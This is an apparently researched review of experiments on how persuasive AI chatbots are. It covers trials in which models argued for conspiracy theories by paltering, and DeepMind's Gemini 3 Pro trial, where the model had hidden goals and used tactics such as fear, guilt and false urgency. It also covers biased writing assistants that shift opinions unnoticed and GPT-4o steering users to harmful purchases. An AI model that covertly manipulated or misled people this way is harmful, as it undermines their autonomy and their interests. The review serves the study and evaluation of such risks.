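| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, then, the truth gave little protection, but it made a difference among the largest shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

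The instruction to use only accurate claims had a much larger effect. It cut GPT-4o's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its power to argue against them. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began to set out accurate facts and ended up making the opposite case. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model.

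The remaining 4.6 points show that a model can mislead people without saying much that is false. It can select suggestive facts and leave out the context, a practice known as paltering. A safeguard that checks each claim separately would miss most of this, and so would evaluators who measure a model's honesty by counting false statements.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly did the opposite of what the researchers asked. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the relevant conversations, and belief in those theories fell by 14 points on average. This result reflects well on its safeguards but doesn't measure its ability to persuade.

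Costello and colleagues left out a neutral comparison group because earlier trials of this kind had found almost no change in one. Their figures are therefore changes from before to after, not strictly treatment effects. The gap between the two directions doesn't depend on assuming that a neutral group would have barely changed. In the first experiment, the two groups started from about the same place and ended up nearly 26 points apart.

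Two other findings are more encouraging. After the conversations in the first experiment, a second chatbot corrected the false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, and people misled in ordinary life may never get one. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised it by at most 9 points, which could have been chance. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they partly believe in private, though nobody in the study posted anything.

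### Why some studies find no gap between AI and people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders. It found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.09. On a question with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point. This means that AI and people were about equally persuasive, not that AI had no effect.

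The studies tested different things, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the AI's lead over champion debaters. The search for the meta-analysis ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 comparisons involved a single written message, so the AI couldn't use its speed in conversation. Some studies also measured how persuasive people thought a message was, which may not match whether it persuaded them.

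The 12 results varied a lot, and chance could not account for about three-quarters of the variation. Hölbling and colleagues could explain most of it by the AI model, the topic and whether there was a conversation, taken together. They warn against relying on this explanation, because a statistical model can fit almost anything with so few results. None of the three factors made a clear difference when they looked at each one separately.

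One study in the meta-analysis shows how much can depend on the choice of model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; first circulated with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author), people took a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

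Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude was better than the human persuaders at steering quiz takers towards both right and wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers got 55% of the questions right, compared with 70% for people who took the quiz alone. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the AI's overall advantage over human persuaders was too small to distinguish from chance, although it was still better at misleading quiz takers. That comparison is also weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

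Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about 1 point per question. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers, and quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments trusted it less afterwards. The human persuaders did not become less persuasive during the quiz. A study with only one question would have measured Claude's lead when it was largest and missed the decline.

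Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage came partly from sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count against this as a general explanation, because the AI used fewer such words than people did but was still more persuasive, and adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead. Information density is the better-supported explanation so far, at least for arguments about policy, though a quiz question with two possible answers leaves less room for a long list of facts.

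### How the design affects the estimates

All of these trials share features that could make their results too high or too low, and they don't all point the same way.

Most participants had only one or a few conversations about each subject, so the estimate could be too low or too high. Further conversations might add to the effect of the first, but the quiz results suggest that people can also learn to distrust a persuader who has misled them.

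Participants often knew or suspected that they were talking to an AI. The researchers in the 2026 debater experiments didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI, and the quiz takers knew only that theirs might be a person or an AI. People are probably persuaded less when they know their partner is trying to persuade them, as the British transparency experiment found. Knowing that the partner is an AI could strengthen or weaken the effect. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, so some participants may have assumed the chatbot was neutral when they would not have assumed that of a campaigner.

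Paying participants and screening them both almost certainly raise the estimates. Costello and colleagues turned away respondents who failed attention checks, and the 2026 debater study excluded people who failed an engagement test. These checks are sensible in an experiment, but they remove the people who would ignore a chatbot in ordinary life.

The researchers usually chose the topics as well. For one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move, and Costello and colleagues accepted only people who were unsure. Both choices probably make the measured effect larger than it would be for firmly held beliefs. They may also make it smaller than it would be for questions that people bring to a chatbot themselves, because somebody who asks for advice about a vaccine or a mortgage wants an answer and may accept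 one more readily than a volunteer with an assigned view to defend.

Developers have usually released newer models by the time researchers publish a trial, so published figures probably understate how persuasive current models are. In the conspiracy experiments, three of the four newer models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, although they also wrote about twice as much and talked to a different sample of people. Published figures aren't necessarily too low, however, since GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-4o and far less willing to mislead.

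Demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want, are the hardest problem to rule out. After ten minutes of arguments for a policy, participants can easily guess which way their second rating is expected to move. People who chatted about a neutral topic get no such hint, so subtracting their average doesn't remove the bias. Demand effects would usually make persuasion look stronger than it is.

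Researchers have several replies, some better than others, to the concern that participants were only trying to please them. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work that found little sign of such demand effects in online experiments. They add that if participants had only wanted to please, those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory would have said they would share it as well as believe it. But people may move a slider to be polite and still refuse to say they would post something embarrassing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for months. This is evidence that the 1.9 points that remained at their follow-up were sincere, but not that the other 11 points ever were.

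The quiz is stronger evidence, because people lost money when they followed the AI to a wrong answer. Comparisons between two persuaders are also fairly reliable. Participants who talked to a debater had about as much reason to please the researchers as those who talked to the AI, so that motive is a less likely explanation for the AI's lead of 4 or 5 points than for its total effect of 14.

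## Experiments on manipulation and on what people do afterwards

Most of the text experiments ended with a survey question, and few recorded whether the chatbot had persuaded people by fair means. In Google DeepMind's trial of its Gemini 3 Pro model, however, Akbulut and colleagues counted the model's manipulative tactics and, after the conversation, gave participants a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or risking a bonus. Two British experiments published soon afterwards used real petitions, and the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

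### One participant's path

The DeepMind trial involved 10,101 people from crowd-working sites. It consisted of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

A British participant in the finance study, for example, believed she was testing an AI investment platform. She went through these steps:

1. She divided an imaginary £1,000 between two funds. The steadier fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25% or more.
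2. The researchers randomly assigned her to one of three groups. One group read six cards that favoured one of the funds. The other two groups chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. For one of these, the model had a hidden goal of promoting a particular fund, but also instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone. For the other, it had the hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
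3. She divided the £1,000 again, and this time her answer was final.
4. She could ask to speak to a professional adviser about using the same strategy with her own money.
5. She received an extra £1, which she could keep or invest in her strategy. The researchers said that a replay of past market data would double the money, leave it unchanged or halve it.
6. After a questionnaire, she went through a debriefing, which disclosed that no investment had taken place, and took a quiz to check that she had understood it.

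The policy study covered a national issue, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition. Participants could offer to sign a petition for the side they ended up supporting, then give part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. The groups were invented, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up. In the health study, participants compared two fictitious supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other. They could then ask to consult a health adviser or spend part of their bonus on a few days' supply.

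Participants thought these choices were real, so their behaviour is more informative than answers to a hypothetical question, though none of them could lose more than a few pounds.

### What counted as an effect

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. A belief had "flipped" if the participant began on the opposite side from the model or the cards and finished on the same side. A belief had been "strengthened" if the participant began on the same side or exactly at the midpoint and covered at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. For example, someone who started with 60% in the riskier fund and heard arguments for it had to finish with at least 80%.

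This makes the results easy to count but loses information. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while someone who moved from 60 to 79 counts as no change.

The researchers also counted commitments in principle, such as a request for advice, and commitments involving money. The table shows the share of eligible people with each outcome. The figures in brackets are odds ratios compared with the cards, so 1 means no difference.

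| Outcome | Cards | Model with hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
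| Finance: asked for advice | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: asked for advice | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The model changed beliefs more than behaviour. In finance, it nearly tripled the share of people whose belief grew stronger, but requests for advice rose by at most 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Only two of the six commitments, the petition and the invested bonus, showed a clear effect. The bonus result is ambiguous, because a conversation about investing might by itself make people confident enough to try it.

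### Differences between subjects and countries

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the trial, reports that the model was least effective at manipulating people about health. The odds ratios support this, but they depend heavily on the cards. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened the beliefs of more eligible people in the health study (59%) than in the finance study (49%). The odds ratio is still much lower for health (1.04) than for finance (4.76), because the cards alone strengthened the beliefs of 58% of people in the health study and only 17% in the finance study.

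The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the reviews more appealing. An odds ratio near 1 therefore means that Gemini did about as well as six one-sided reviews, not that it couldn't influence people's choice of supplement.

Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other two subjects, perhaps because safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Results from one subject were a poor guide to results in the others.

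The researchers also compared India with the UK or the US on each outcome, and 22 of the 24 comparisons showed a clear difference. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments, even though their beliefs strengthened less often.

These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they show that behavior differed between countries, but not that the AI had a stronger effect in one of them. Indian participants might sign more petitions even without talking to an AI. They also considered different policies, on issues such as farm subsidies and the status of gig workers. To show that people in one country are more susceptible to AI, researchers would need to measure the difference between the model and card groups within each country, then compare those treatment effects.

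### Why more manipulation added little

To measure propensity, an AI judge read the model's replies in the policy conversations and looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- unfair blame or hostility towards another group
- doubt about the person's own perception or memory
- doubt about the people and institutions around them
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform

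The judge found at least one of these in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Nobody had asked for manipulation in the second case, so a developer can't prevent it just by blocking prompts that ask for it.

Both rates are rough estimates. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. People also found the borderline cases hard, and experts agreed with laypeople no more often than chance. Still, the judge's errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 30% and 9%.

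The rates were also much higher in simulated conversations, at 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. The researchers could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no person would see the results. A propensity score from simulated users may therefore not match how the model behaves with people.

In the policy study, the manipulation instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made no clear difference to any of the four outcomes. One likely reason is that both versions of the model argued the same side and could make the same factual case for it. If the facts changed people's minds, as the 2025 experiments on information density suggest, adding an appeal to guilt would have had little further effect. Also, about 70% of the replies from the model told to manipulate contained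 none of the eight tactics.

The tactics may still have had a small effect, so the trial is better evidence that they add little than that they add nothing. In all 12 rows of the table, the outcome was at least as common with the manipulative instructions as with the hidden goal alone. These aren't 12 independent results, because the same people contributed to several rows, but we would expect a consistent pattern like this if the tactics had a small effect.

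The health study was an exception. The model flipped 55% of opposing beliefs when told to manipulate and 41% when it had only a hidden goal, a gap too large to put down to chance. The researchers didn't count tactics in the health conversations, so manipulation may not explain the gap. Participants also rated the model as more knowledgeable and engaging when it was told to manipulate, and it may just have talked more freely.

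### Fear, guilt and the problem of cause

Akbulut and colleagues also examined whether particular tactics were correlated with particular outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act in line with the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions.

The researchers didn't randomise individual tactics, so the results don't establish that fear and guilt backfire. The model chose when to use each tactic, and it may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The two tactics might still backfire, since people who notice pressure often resist it.

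A made-up example shows how this could mislead. Suppose 100 participants are stubborn and 100 are open-minded, and that 10% of the stubborn ones and 50% of the open-minded ones will change their minds whatever tactic the model uses. The model appeals to fear with 60 of the stubborn participants and 20 of the open-minded ones. Of the 80 people who hear an appeal to fear, 16 (20%) change their minds. Of the other 120 people, 44 (37%) do. Appeals to fear seem to backfire, although they have no effect in this example.

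The topic could also create a misleading link between appeals to fear and outcomes, because facial recognition may invite more of these appeals than rail policy does, and people may also hold firmer views about it. The researchers tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance. They also revised the original results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. A proper test would randomly assign some participants to a model told to use fear and others to the same model told to avoid it.

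Akbulut and colleagues list other limits besides the lack of real harm and of tests on vulnerable people. The trial used only text and studied one person at a time, so it offers little evidence about how groups or whole societies are manipulated. It also left out companionship, romance and mental health, where people may confide more in a chatbot than they would about rail policy. King cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next, and is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs.

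### Signing real petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to do something with an effect outside the study. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, they assigned each participant one of several real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs.

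Participants talked to a model for about seven minutes, either about the petition or about a neutral topic. The persuasive models had instructions to get a signature without revealing this aim. To sign, participants then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and submit the form. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

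The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the second experiment, that means about 20 more people in every 100 signed than would have otherwise. The second experiment used different instructions and some different models and petitions, so its larger effect doesn't show that AI is becoming more persuasive.

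Effects on other actions were smaller or less certain. In the first experiment, participants gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus, about 8 pence, to the organisation behind the petition. They could also raise money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this increase could not be distinguished from chance when the child poverty petition was excluded.

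The donation result looks weak beside the earlier experiment in which an AI outdid professional canvassers by adding 21 pence to gifts out of £1. The two experiments used different charities and models, but they also set different tasks. The AI in the earlier experiment was trying to raise money, whereas most conversations in the later one aimed to get a signature. Models may be much better at getting people to take the specific action they are asked for than related actions. This could also help explain the modest effects on behaviour in the DeepMind trial, where the model's goal was to change people's preferences and the chance to sign or pay came afterwards. The comparison is loose because DeepMind compared its model with one-sided cards rather than a neutral chat.

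### When opinions and actions come apart

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether what changes opinions most also changes behaviour most, as researchers often assume. Within each experiment, they compared conditions to see whether those that most increased support for the petitions also produced the most extra signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions: five AI models, each with three types of persuasive instructions.

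The two effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily have been due to chance.

These correlations are weak evidence on their own. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about -0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions the range is even wider. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect. And because the researchers compared conditions, not individuals, they can't rule out that a person whose opinion changes is more likely to sign.

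The evidence on instructions is stronger because the researchers did randomise them. In the first experiment, telling the model to provide information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly chosen persuasive instructions. But the two kinds of instruction increased signatures by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points.

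In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in share signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Combination of all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Gradually larger verbal commitments | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies fell within this range. They appealed to emotion, to the participant's self-image, to the regret they might feel about not acting, or to evidence that individual actions make a difference. Even the least effective strategy worked fairly well, so the choice of strategy mattered much less for signatures than for opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a further sign that attention may be the main bottleneck.

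They explain the gap between opinions and actions with a distinction from political science. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means changing someone's mind, while mobilisation means getting people who already agree to act. In their experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

This analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. If the result holds up, attitude tests miss people who could matter a great deal to a campaign. A party might gain more from getting its supporters to vote than from converting a few opponents, and an extremist group might want sympathisers to act.

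Participants in these experiments were paid, and some may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. This is less likely than with a survey answer, because signing meant giving a real name and email address, but that is still a small thing to do. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on more demanding behaviour, such as vaccination or changes in diet.

Tests that measure only attitudes are still useful for studying public opinion, which matters in itself, but they are much less suitable for deciding which model or prompt is most dangerous. An evaluator who looked only at opinions would have identified the information strategy as the main concern, though it produced the fewest signatures. Such tests could also overstate the effect on behaviour, since in the DeepMind finance study people's beliefs changed a lot while their requests for advice changed little or not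 at all. Evaluators worried about a particular action should give the model the goal of getting people to take it, then measure whether they do.

### From results to company decisions

In September 2025, about five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. A Google DeepMind representative said at the time that the company had developed new evaluations for this risk, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

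The framework is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes precautions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the policy, a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially.
- It can do so in specified high-stakes contexts, over the course of its interactions with people.
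- This can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The company sets an "alert threshold" below the level as an early warning. When a model crosses it, staff assess how close the model is to the level and plan a response. They can raise the threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable. If a model does reach the level, the company must put safeguards in place and argue in writing that they are sufficient before releasing the model to the public.

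The DeepMind trial supplied evidence for this process. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among the four main risks its framework covers, and Akbulut and colleagues describe their study as an expanded account of the methods and results behind the report. Their results bear mainly on the first two conditions. The trial covered three topics chosen for their high stakes. Gemini 3 Pro substantially changed beliefs about investments and slightly changed behaviour.

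The third condition requires a judgement that no such trial can settle. Nothing in the definition links an odds ratio of 4.76 for an imaginary £1,000 to severe harm. To make that link, the company would have to estimate who might misuse the model, how many people they would reach and how much each person might lose. The political petition results suggest that it should also consider whether the aim was to change beliefs or behaviour, because a trial of one may reveal little about the other.

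Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons of mass destruction and the risk that models escape human control, but not manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the new version as an improvement but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. That criticism applies especially to manipulation, because the decision depends so much on estimates that go beyond the experiments.

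### The European rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses "subliminal techniques", which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as those due to age or disability. Both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is meant to help developers comply with the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues.

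The DeepMind trial only partly fits these rules. The eight tactics are evidence of manipulation, but most are not subliminal in the ordinary sense, because a person can see an appeal to guilt on the screen. The changes in belief and behaviour show that the model influenced people's decisions, but not that it caused significant harm, which no ethical trial could show.

Counting tactics also misses that the model concealed its goal in both chatbot groups. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as open about its goals, so a conversation could contain none of the eight tactics and still not meet their definition.

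The Act can also apply to a system whose model is well below DeepMind's capability level. That level concerns what a model could do on a severe scale, while Article 5 concerns how somebody uses an AI system, and significant harm to one person can be enough. For example, a chatbot that manipulated a customer out of their savings could break the law.

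## Influence that people do not notice

In Google DeepMind's trial, the model did not disclose which fund, policy or supplement it was promoting. Critics of persuasion tests worry about such covert influence because people can't resist an attempt they haven't noticed. A person might not perceive the message, might read it without realising that it has an aim, or might see the aim without realising that their own view has changed. Only the last two can happen in studies of AI, because these studies use messages that people can see.

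### How people defend themselves

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, criticised theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people learn about it, including what advertisers and salespeople want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* explains that people can use this knowledge only once they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them. A branded drink in a television drama looks like part of the story, so viewers have no reason to think of counter-arguments. A notice that the brand paid to be there lets them prepare a defence. They may also resist simply because they resent the pressure, a reaction that psychologists call reactance.

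Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, note that experimenters typically don't tell participants that a persuasive message is coming, partly so that the message will change more minds. They cite an earlier review of 12 studies in which warnings reduced persuasion by an average of about 0.37 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.18). But on topics that mattered little to them, people who were warned sometimes moved towards the message before hearing it, presumably to avoid feeling gullible when it persuaded them later.

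A consent form that discloses an AI's persuasive aim can put participants on guard against persuasion before the conversation starts. Telling them only that their partner is an AI may not, because they can know this without knowing that it is meant to persuade them.

Paid experiments also make it harder for people to resist persuasion by avoiding the message. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, sort the ways people resist into four groups: avoiding the message, contesting it, interpreting it in a biased way, and strengthening their confidence in their own view. In ordinary life, anyone can close a chat window, but a participant in a paid experiment has to finish the conversation to get paid.

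### Weighing arguments and counting them

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes how people process a message. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content. People weigh the arguments when they are motivated and able to think hard about them, and otherwise rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is. With many messages, they do some of both.

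*The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) illustrates the difference with an experiment from 1984. Students read three strong arguments for raising tuition fees, three weak ones, or all six. If the proposal concerned their own university, they judged the arguments on their merits. If it concerned a distant university, they mostly counted the arguments and assumed that more was better.

In the 2026 experiments with elite debaters, a persuader's total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Unnoticed influence could be one reason. Participants could see every claim on the screen, but those with no stake in the policy may not have realised that the number of claims persuaded them.

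The model also implies that a survey taken a few minutes later overstates this kind of persuasion. According to Petty, changes of mind made with little thought fade sooner, give way more easily to counter-arguments and affect behaviour less. To test whether chatbots persuade people through the sheer number of arguments, an evaluator could repeat the tuition experiment with a chatbot, varying the number of arguments, their strength and how much the issue affects the participant.

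### Could AI find weaknesses that people haven't?

People developed their defences against persuasion in response to human persuaders. An AI system can hold far more conversations than any person, and a developer can train it on the ones that worked, so it might discover tactics that no human has found. Beth Barnes makes this case in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3. Short conversations with quick feedback are well suited to machine learning, and she calculated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute chats with people earning $20 an hour, who could report their opinions after each chat.

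Barnes also gives the main counter-argument, which is evolutionary. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate us. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defends a fuller version of this view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people have "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental checks on what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. If listening had regularly harmed people, they would have stopped, and communication would have broken down.

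Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. Barnes notes that political canvassing seems to have small effects and that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, had little success, although she suspects the agency didn't run it very well.

The evolutionary argument gives good reason to doubt that there is a trick that would work on almost anyone in a short conversation. It is weaker for sources unlike any our ancestors met. A chatbot might answer a thousand everyday questions correctly and then mislead someone on the one question they can't check. Trusting the chatbot would be sensible given its record, so vigilance might not help.

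Barnes thought influence that people do not notice was more likely than deception that works even on people who expect it. She gave a 30% chance that developers could build an assistant that about half of users would trust for advice more than their friends, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave only a 15% chance to a system that could win the trust of about half the people it talked to after they had heard that it might lie. She called these figures "very made-up".

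The post-training in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of the optimisation argument, though it used about one five-hundredth as many conversations as Barnes imagined. It made the models only modestly more persuasive and revealed no dramatic weakness. The most effective instruction was still to provide facts, which human persuaders have always been able to do.

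But this test couldn't have revealed a new tactic, because the system only chose among replies that an ordinary chatbot had written. A better test would train the chatbot itself on increasing numbers of conversations. If its persuasive effect kept growing with more training, even after researchers accounted for the number of claims it made, they would have reason to look for a new tactic. They would also need to measure opinions some time after the chat, or the model might only learn how to get polite agreement at the end of it. For now, misplaced trust in a useful assistant seems a more realistic concern than a powerful, undiscovered persuasion tactic.

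### Messages too brief to see

The most famous claim of a secret way to persuade people was based on an invented result. In 1957, the market researcher James Vicary announced that sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola had risen after he flashed messages about them on a cinema screen, too briefly for the audience to notice.

Later researchers found a much smaller effect than Vicary had claimed. In 2006, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus flashed the name of an iced tea at participants who couldn't consciously see it. This made participants more likely to choose that brand, but only if they were thirsty. Follow-up studies have had mixed results. At most, this work suggests that a word people don't consciously see can influence a choice they are already about to make.

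Subliminal messaging has little bearing on chatbots, because a word flashed for a fraction of a second can't convey an argument, and users can see everything a chatbot writes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans harmful subliminal techniques, but its ban on purposefully deceptive ones is more relevant to the experiments on AI persuasion.

### Writing assistants with opinions

An AI system can influence people without addressing them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers had configured it to favour one side, without telling the participants.

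People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in their posts for the side its suggestions favored. But on average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

The assistant also affected participants' answers to a survey afterwards. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations for each version of the assistant.

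Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced: 10% did when it agreed with their own view, and 30% when it disagreed. Between 20% and 34% thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

These figures don't quite establish that the assistant changed minds unnoticed, though they are often taken as proof of it. The share of people who said that social media was good for society rose by 10 percentage points, and at least 20% of people thought the assistant had affected their argument, so in principle the whole change could have come from people who were aware of the influence. Researchers can't settle this by looking only at people who noticed nothing, because those people were not randomly assigned to be unaware and may differ from the rest in other ways.

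In a later study, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment, which was about standardised testing in schools. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group, so the arguments alone can't explain the result.

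Writing itself may have caused the effect. People sometimes work out what they believe from what they have just written, or adjust their views to be consistent with it. The suggestions may instead have made arguments for one side easier to recall. The experiments could not separate these explanations. If either of the first two is right, the influence would be hard to guard against, because people are wary of what others say and the text was partly the participant's own.

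Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions, which might mean that seeing the suggestions was enough to influence them. But people who reject every suggestion probably differ from other participants, so comparing them with the whole unaided group isn't a fair test.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. People with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the comparison group did not. Again, most people thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* adds that they tended not to notice that their views had changed.

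Both teams tested assistants with a strong bias. In the 2023 study, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. The researchers also picked a topic on which few people had firm views. An assistant with a mild, accidental bias would probably have a smaller effect on each user, but it might have millions of users.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of advice. The researchers told 233 people that it was about personalised help with decisions. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The researchers designed one of the four options in each situation to be the best and the other three to be harmful, for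 instance a product that probably didn't exist or a cheap one with a costly subscription.

Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. In one group, the chatbot was instructed to help. In the second, it had a hidden goal of steering the person to a particular harmful option. In the third, it had the same hidden goal and a list of established manipulation strategies.

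| Result | Neutral chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
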